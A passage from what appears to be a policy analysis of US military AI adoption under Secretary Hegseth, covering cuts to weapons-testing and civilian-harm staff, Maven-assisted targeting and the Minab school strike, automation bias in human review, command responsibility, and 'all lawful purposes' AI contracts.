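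The department has since renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the renamed office to tell the public as much as its predecessor had.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The January strategy is the clearest statement of what the Department of War wants these officials to prioritize. In that memorandum, Hegseth told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not specify how imperfect a system's alignment could be.

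The memorandum turns this preference into targets. The AI office must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat that ability as a primary criterion. Leaders of seven priority projects must report progress every month, focusing on how quickly they deploy AI. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to the mission. The memorandum also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", but it sets no comparable limit on how often a system may make targeting errors.

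Hegseth argued that rivals were running a "wartime arms race" and that the old process for developing weapons assumed a predictable path that could take decades. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) supports the complaint about delay, finding that 79 of the department's major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Delay can also kill people, since troops at a base under drone attack may be safer with an imperfect interceptor than with none.

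That argument is much stronger for some systems than for others. A clerk can correct a model's mistake in a supply order the next day, but a mistake in recognizing a target may be irreversible. The memorandum ranks the risks the same way for both. In the speech, Hegseth said that the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks" and that people who wanted to block progress could "work somewhere else". A tester who has found a serious fault could reasonably worry about being seen as blocking progress.

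GAO's work also casts doubt on whether testing causes most of the delay. It found that weapons programs often start with optimistic assumptions, which tests later expose. Leading companies go faster by involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly as they refine a product. GAO made 13 recommendations to bring military policy closer to that practice. The department and the services agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. GAO listed all 13 as open in March 2026, and most of the promised revisions were due by the end of 2026 or 2027.

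In November 2025, as part of an overhaul of weapons buying, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce and modernize its oversight of testing. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said then, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This approach reduces the risk to troops if a sound weapon reaches them sooner, but increases it if the weapon has a fault that testers would have found.

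Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He rejected "equitable AI" as social ideology, but the equitable principle the department adopted in 2020 calls for reducing unintended bias, which in targeting is partly a question of accuracy. Software that tends to label men in certain clothing as fighters will get innocent people killed. Directive 3000.09 still requires consistency with the 2020 principles, so the manager of an AI weapon must meet both the older standard and the new one. The January strategy orders the AI office to align existing guidance with it.

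A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. This fairly describes what can happen to the department's internal rules, but it goes too far if applied to testing that Congress requires, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. However, statutory requirements offer less protection if the office that carries them out is understaffed.

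### Cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, created in 1983, to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions and to end contractor support within a week. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and because the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

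The office previously had 126 civilian positions and had filled 106 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). After the cuts, it recovered to 45. The cuts were uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the land warfare team went from 19 positions to 5 and the air warfare team from 14 to 6, while the cyber team lost only one of its 10. Military Times reported that the office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies. The office's *2025 Annual Report* nevertheless listed autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must keep up with.

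Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they now had more programs to cover, some outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. These employees have an interest in defending their office, but GAO also confirmed specific losses, including about two months of disrupted access to test data because a support contract ended. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

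The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Not all of the drop was lost scrutiny, because some of the programs removed had finished testing and the department had canceled or merged others. The office removed still others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

New kinds of weapon may be left off the testing office's list more often. The department has a fast-track process, called the middle tier of acquisition, that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these projects, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic tests. An autonomous drone on this track would still need the tests and approvals in Directive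 3000.09, but the testing office might not follow the work closely.

Hegseth's order also eliminated the office's deputy director posts, whose holders had roughly the standing of a two-star general, and more junior staff took on their duties. Junior officials can find the same flaws in a test, but their lower rank may make it harder to get a general to delay a program.

Congress has objected with limited effect. It required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job and asked for a report within 60 days on the effects of the reorganization. By May 2026 the report had not arrived. In August a group of lawmakers argued that the department was not meeting the funding requirement, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat. They asked the department to provide the analysis behind the cuts and restore the office's staff.

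The public can now see less of what the remaining testers find. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department said it did this to strengthen "operational security". The watchdog group POGO pointed out that the reports were unclassified and that federal law requires an unclassified version to be published online. In August, anyone who knew the address could still open many of the files, which makes the security reason hard to accept.

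### Military lawyers and civilian harm

Testing can show that a weapon usually hits its intended target. Lawyers and specialists in civilian harm help commanders decide whether to attack that target, and Hegseth has changed both groups.

When Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, he said he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who did not act as roadblocks. A defense secretary is entitled to choose senior advisers, and a lawyer can be too cautious. But the dismissals give other military lawyers a reason to think that an unwelcome opinion could end their careers. The dismissals do not prove that any commander has since received worse advice. Legal advice on strikes is usually confidential, so the public would have trouble seeing whether lawyers had become less willing to object.

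The civilian-harm program began in 2022 under the previous defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. A drone strike in Kabul the year before had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The program placed specialists in military commands to help planners understand where civilians were and to learn from mistaken strikes. If targeting software labelled a clinic as a command post, one of these specialists might notice the error.

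In early 2025 the department moved to close or shrink the offices behind the program. Hegseth had long argued that restrictive rules and excessive legal caution made troops less effective, and he made lethality the department's priority. He could not abolish the program's central body, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, on his own because Congress had written it into law, but that did not guarantee the center enough staff to be useful.

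### Cases in which internal control worked

The military has stopped a bad weapon on its own before. In the early 1980s the Army was buying the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun that used radar and a computer to track and prioritize targets. It performed poorly in realistic tests, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in 1985, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion. The Army had wanted the gun, so canceling it meant overruling a service. Congress created the testing office partly because of the gun's troubles.

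Investigations have a more mixed record. After the investigation into the Kunduz hospital attack, 16 people were disciplined. After the Kabul strike, the military at first defended its decision and admitted the error only after journalists had examined the evidence. An Air Force inspector then found that the team had misinterpreted what it saw, but found no violation of the law, and nobody was disciplined. Austin still tried to correct the causes through his program. Internal control, with outside pressure, produced a reform in that case, but a later secretary was able to weaken it.

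The reviews of autonomous weapons are harder to judge because the department keeps them private. Outsiders cannot count how many weapons the reviewers approved, changed or rejected. Even a low number of rejections would not show whether the reviews are strict, since a service might fix or abandon a doubtful weapon before asking for approval. The defense committees, which receive the department's yearly reports, are better placed to judge.

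## Whether commanders can supervise what AI recommends

When software proposes a target, most of the military's controls depend on a person who can reject it. The directive's standard of human judgment depends on that person, as does Sankar's assurance that AI does not pick the targets. But the assurance means little if the officer who approves a strike cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

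### The Maven Smart System

The most important software here is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops and Google left in 2018, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the military. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

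Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drew up attack options, including the direction of approach and the munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them.

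"Supported" therefore covers very different kinds of help. Maven may have found a missile launcher that no analyst had noticed, or it may only have matched an aircraft to a bunker that analysts had listed years earlier. The number of supported strikes does not show how often an officer relied on the software to decide what to hit.

Accounts of Claude's part in this also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized documents and Maven suggested the targets. Amodei has said that such a use would not breach Anthropic's limits. Under either account, the officer still had to judge a list that software had helped produce.

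Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Army corps had found that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a great deal since then, so those figures are out of date. But higher accuracy would not remove the need for review, and it might make reviewers less careful.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias". An officer may follow a wrong recommendation, such as approving a strike on a school because software lists it as a barracks. An officer may also overlook a danger because the software did not flag it, such as a school next to a real barracks.

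Few published experiments have tested serving commanders with real targeting software, so most of the evidence comes from other people and other tasks. One of the closest tests of a language model involved doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

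All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped, but it shows that trained professionals remained vulnerable. The physicians could also consult other sources and had far longer for each case than an officer might have for a target.

How a review is organized can worsen people's bias toward accepting AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct every error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored it. A targeting cell could create the same problem by asking officers to justify rejections in writing but not approvals.

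Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Across two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then had to recall the symbol shown with one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answers. They did so in most cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

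The participants were not soldiers, and the task left them unsure of their own memory, which is when people are most tempted to rely on a second opinion. An analyst with an hour and a good photograph should do better. But officers most want advice when the evidence is ambiguous, and they cannot always tell whether the advice is better than their own guess.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to trust AI too much.

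Training and interface design have each reduced over-reliance on automated advice in some experiments. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces on 199 people and found that making users think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance more than just showing them an explanation. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A military that judges software by how much people use it, as the January strategy does, could easily discard those designs.

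American forces have made this kind of error before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified both aircraft as missiles. The crews were legally and technically able to hold fire, but they had very little time to question the identification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, partly blamed the crews' uncritical trust in the automation.

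### How many wrong targets get through

A calculation with invented figures shows how time and bias interact. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and reviewers have 200 hours in total, or 12 minutes for each target. If 5% of the proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they remove 30 wrong targets and let 20 through. The actual rates for Maven are not public, and the pace Sankar described would allow less than 12 minutes for each target.

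The table varies the assumptions.

| Change to the starting case | Minutes per target | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 |
| The software is wrong half as often (2.5%) | 12 | 10 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 12 | 10 |
| Reviewers trust the software more and catch 30% | 12 | 35 |
| Reviewer-hours double, and reviewers catch 70% | 24 | 15 |
| Proposed targets double, and reviewers catch 40% | 6 | 60 |

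The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve equals the number of targets the software proposes, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. More review time lowers that number only if reviewers use it to find more errors, so doubling their hours may help less than making the software more accurate.

The last row has the worst result because more proposals bring more errors even if reviewers stay equally accurate, and reviewers will probably be less accurate when they have less time for each target. Software that identifies targets better than human analysts can therefore still increase the number of mistaken strikes if commanders use the time it saves to attack more targets.

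The calculation also assumes that reviewers could find any of the errors if they looked hard enough. Suppose instead that half of the 50 bad targets come from an outdated database that the reviewers also consult. They catch none of those 25, because the database contains the same errors, and they miss 10 of the other 25, so 35 bad targets pass. Giving reviewers enough extra time to catch 80% of the other errors would reduce the total only to 30. Checking against a separate source that exposes 60% of the outdated records would reduce it to 20, with no extra time spent on the other errors.

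Commanders can also devote more of the review hours to the targets most likely to be wrong. If 200 of the targets stand close to homes and contain 40 of the 50 errors, reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of those targets and just under four minutes on each of the rest. If they then caught 85% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second, 14 wrong targets would pass instead of 20. This works only if someone knows where the homes are, which was part of the civilian-harm specialists' job.

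### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab in mid-morning, while children were in the building. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

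The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion within two weeks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

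The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that no stray missile or blast from a neighboring target caused the damage. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported in September that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The finding about the point of impact suggests that the error lay in choosing the target, which better missile guidance would not have prevented, but it does not establish that anyone in the chain of command knew the building was a school.

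The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and was active on social media, but the target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command still labelled the building as military.

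The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the record.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, said that the base was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinized. Reviewers would normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of images. A separate process, target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. Central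 Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted this one.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, the shortage of skilled reviewers began before the Iran war and Hegseth's cuts.

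#### What AI did and did not do

Officials who discussed the preliminary inquiry in March thought the error was probably an ordinary human one and not the result of new technology, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by Oman Observer. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts had identified this fixed site long before. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

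Bloomberg's investigation complicates this account. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

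These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, Maven drew on it, and other people accepted the result. On that reading, AI did not originate the error, but it may have passed it along and made it look newly confirmed. But all of this rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether Central Command would have struck the school without Maven's recommendation, how long anyone looked at the target, or whether a language model handled any of the documents about it. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

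Automation bias is at most part of the explanation. Even a reviewer who did not trust Maven at all could have checked its recommendation against the official database and found that the two agreed. To catch the error, the reviewer needed a recent photograph, the 2019 note or the school's website, and having a human in the process did not provide any of these.

Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the command uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes are sensible responses to the failure investigators described, and the military corrected itself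 without an order from a court or Congress. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an error there can return.

AI now also does some civilian protection work. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work after cutting key staff. An assistant that searches public maps for schools could be a real improvement. But if it uses the same outdated records as Maven, the two systems will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will reassure an officer more than it should.

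It is uncertain whether AI has made American strikes safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the military introduced it. The software may not have caused the rise, because the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia and carried out many more of them in the same period. Still, the findings undercut any claim that AI had already been shown to protect civilians.

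### When a commander is answerable

In everyday use, "command responsibility" means that commanders answer for what happens under them. The legal doctrine is narrower. It makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita under an early version of the doctrine after the Second World War, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946.

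The doctrine of command responsibility fits software badly because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. If the officers who relied on the program made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. When a commander approves a strike that software proposed, the more direct question is whether the commander's own decision was lawful.

Courts judge that decision by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind, and acquitted him of that charge. But commanders cannot simply remain ignorant, because the law of armed conflict requires them to take feasible precautions to verify a target. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised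 in 2023, commanders must also presume that a building is civilian unless the available information shows otherwise.

Suppose Maven recommends a warehouse as a target and the commander approves it. The commander would be answerable for ignoring a technician's warning that the underlying images were seven years old and newer ones were available, for skipping a required check, or for using the software for a task it had failed in tests. If the system had passed its tests, every available source supported the recommendation and the warehouse still turned out to be a shelter, the commander would probably have broken no law.

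Critics see a gap in accountability in the last case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon does something nobody could have predicted, blaming the programmer or the commander is unfair and punishing the machine is meaningless. Human Rights Watch made a similar legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Both were writing about weapons that choose their own targets. With decision support, a person approves each strike, so there is always someone to blame, but that person can be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with fourteen seconds for each target might take the blame for a system that other people chose, tested and filled with data.

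Defenders of command oversight reply that the commander answers for the decision to rely on the system. The law of war manual places legal duties on people, not weapons, and in 2019 the countries discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, including the United States, agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. Commanders have always used imperfect tools. A commander who uses an old map to direct artillery fire is responsible for not getting a better one, even though the error was in the map.

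This reply is stronger than critics allow, because commanders can often foresee that errors will occur even when they can't foresee which targets will be wrong. In the illustrative calculation, a commander who knows the two rates can expect about 20 wrong targets to pass. That commander has chosen to accept those errors and can fairly be asked to justify the choice, for example by showing that delay would have led to more deaths.

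But the reply works only if commanders have that information. A commander cannot make a considered decision to rely on software whose error rates no one has measured, and the officials who fielded it without those measurements bear more of the responsibility. The people who decide how much to test and how many reviewers to employ mostly work in the Pentagon, well above the officer who approves a target. Criminal law rarely covers such decisions, so any consequences would have to come from superiors, inspectors or Congress.

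Responsibility for Minab could fall on the analysts who left the record unchanged, the Central Command staff who accepted the target, or the officials who reduced the specialist staff. Only a thorough investigation can determine each group's share. The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, a step toward independence. Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

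Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires serious study of the strike to prevent the next one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found experimental support for holding people to account. They had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes erred. Students who expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed the aid's bad advice less often than those who did not. Officers who expect an inquiry into a mistaken strike to go unpublished have less reason to check automated advice carefully.

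## What "all lawful purposes" allows and forbids

Under an "all lawful purposes" contract, the only limit on how the military may use a company's model is a judgment about what the law permits, and such judgments can conflict. For example, the UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, and the White House rejected the finding.

### Where the wording came from

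The phrase "all lawful purposes" has no single official form. The Department of War used "any lawful use" in its January AI strategy memorandum, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment had until 8 July to put that wording into the department's contracts for AI services. The wording appears in the passage that redefines "Responsible AI", and Hegseth did not define "lawful" anywhere in the memorandum.

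Defense One (2026) took the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. That fairly describes what a supplier can insist on. The clause leaves the department's own stricter rules, such as Directive 3000.09, in force. But unless a contract names the directive, a supplier would have trouble showing that a breach of it also made the use unlawful.

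In February, Emil Michael wanted OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to accept that the military must be able to use "any model for all lawful use cases", Defense One (2026) reported. A senior official was confident that every company except Anthropic would agree, but people familiar with the talks told Axios that this was far from certain (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). According to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*, xAI accepted "all lawful uses" on classified systems on 23 February, and OpenAI then accepted "all lawful purposes" while keeping its own safety guardrails. By May the Pentagon had also reached "any lawful use" deals with Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

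A lawyer could distinguish a lawful purpose from a lawful use, since an army can pursue a lawful purpose, such as defending a base, by unlawful means. Nothing public suggests that anyone intended this distinction, and both sides have treated the two wordings as equivalent.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

For a model that helps choose targets, the most important law is the law of armed conflict. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, notes that the rules of distinction and proportionality still bind the United States as customary law. The Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

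Suppose software studies drone video and proposes a truck outside a workshop as a target, because it appears to be carrying rockets.

**Distinction** requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An object is a military target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The truck qualifies while it carries rockets. If the driver unloads them and goes back to hauling vegetables, it probably stops qualifying, although it looks the same from above. Software can therefore identify the truck correctly and still propose an unlawful target.

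Tanks are an easier case because they are military by nature. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that in a war between regular armies, distinction often means recognizing objects, which machines can do. It makes a similar argument about surrender. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, such as by laying down arms and raising both hands, so software needs to recognize the signal, not the soldier's state of mind.

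Wounded soldiers are a harder case because the law protects those whom an attacker should recognize as unable to defend themselves, and some attackers can see more than others. A helicopter crew can recognize far less than an infantryman standing over a trench, and it breaks no rule by missing what only the infantryman could see. The same reasoning would excuse an attack by a drone with poor sensors. An army's duty to choose the less harmful weapon would not fully correct for this, because it protects civilians, not wounded enemies.

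**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It allows some attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians. If people are queuing at a bakery beside the truck, software may be able to count them and estimate the blast, but the commander has to decide whether their deaths would be excessive, and the law has no formula for that. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have to decide without knowing where the attack will happen. Trumbull imagines one that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might find a tank in an open field, where a strike would endanger nobody else, or in the middle of a city.

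**Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. For the truck, that could mean checking the age of the video, getting a view from another sensor or waiting until the truck has left the bakery. An officer whose troops are under rocket fire has less time, so less is feasible. Attackers must also call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A commander cannot do that with a weapon that is out of radio contact, so the weapon itself would need some way to detect that the target is civilian.

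None of these rules requires certainty. Trumbull stresses that the law does not impose strict liability (liability for any civilian harm, regardless of fault).

### International rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as such. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, but the year's main conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without starting them. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

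Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but an Associated Press report on ABC News gives the same outcome.

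International law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so an "all lawful purposes" contract does not include one, and that is unlikely to change before 2028. Even then, Russia or the United States could block a binding text. If the United States did join a treaty, its limits would normally apply to the contract without renegotiation, which is an advantage over a fixed list of exclusions.

Anthropic sought a contractual ban on roughly the weapons that the diplomats have been discussing. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out that the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude fit a description in the negotiators' December 2025 draft of weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the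 governments meeting in Geneva in March to push back against the Pentagon's rejection of that limit.

### Lawful, reliable and wise

An "all lawful purposes" clause addresses only whether a use is legal, not whether the system works well enough for it or whether the military would be wise to go ahead.

Trumbull gives the example of a drone that hunts for armored vehicles and dives into them. In tests it identifies 99% of armored vehicles, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle. The table applies those rates to four situations, using invented numbers of vehicles and assuming the commander sends enough drones to check each vehicle once.

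| Situation | Armored vehicles | School buses | Expected strikes on armored vehicles | Expected strikes on buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 20 | 0 | 19.8 | 0 |
| A town at night, with school parking lots off limits | 20 | 1 | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| The same town on a school morning | 20 | 40 | 19.8 | 4 |
| The same morning, after most of the enemy has left | 2 | 40 | 2 | 4 |

The drone is the same in every row, but in the last row about two in three strikes hit a bus. The table may also understate how often the drone would attack buses. If drones looked at the same bus ten times and each look carried a separate one-in-ten risk, the chance of an attack on it would be 65%. Real errors would probably be less independent, since the bus looks much the same each time.

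Trumbull suggests limiting how the drone is used. The commander could fly it only at night, keep it 500 feet from any school and fit a smaller warhead. Such limits could make a weapon lawful even if it seems unacceptable at first. But the commander would know to set them only if someone had tested the drone on school buses. A test that used only tanks would have produced the 99% figure without showing how the drone responds to buses.

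A use can be lawful but plainly unreliable. Suppose the drone misidentifies American vehicles instead of buses, mistaking one friendly armored vehicle in ten for an enemy one. The Army wants to use it in empty desert, where no civilians are at risk, and the law's targeting rules do not cover accidental attacks on one's own side. An officer who ignored the test results might face discipline, but the law of armed conflict would not forbid the attack. The supplier could object that the drone would kill American soldiers, but that is an objection about reliability, which has no force under an "all lawful purposes" contract.

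Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, because commanders and operators may die if they fail. That incentive is strongest for preventing friendly fire and weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians. Horowitz added that the incentives and training of troops in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

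A lawful and reliable use can still be unwise. The drone might work perfectly against a tank column near the border of a nuclear-armed neighbor but bring that neighbor into the war. Taking more care than the law requires can also have military benefits. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, their success rate rose. This is a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that extra care must make an army less effective.

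Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how well the weapons work. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line and is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Horowitz finds this ethical objection unpersuasive if the weapon is more accurate than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains accountable for using it. Better test results could resolve most of Anthropic's stated objection, but not this disagreement.

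### When using an unreliable weapon is unlawful

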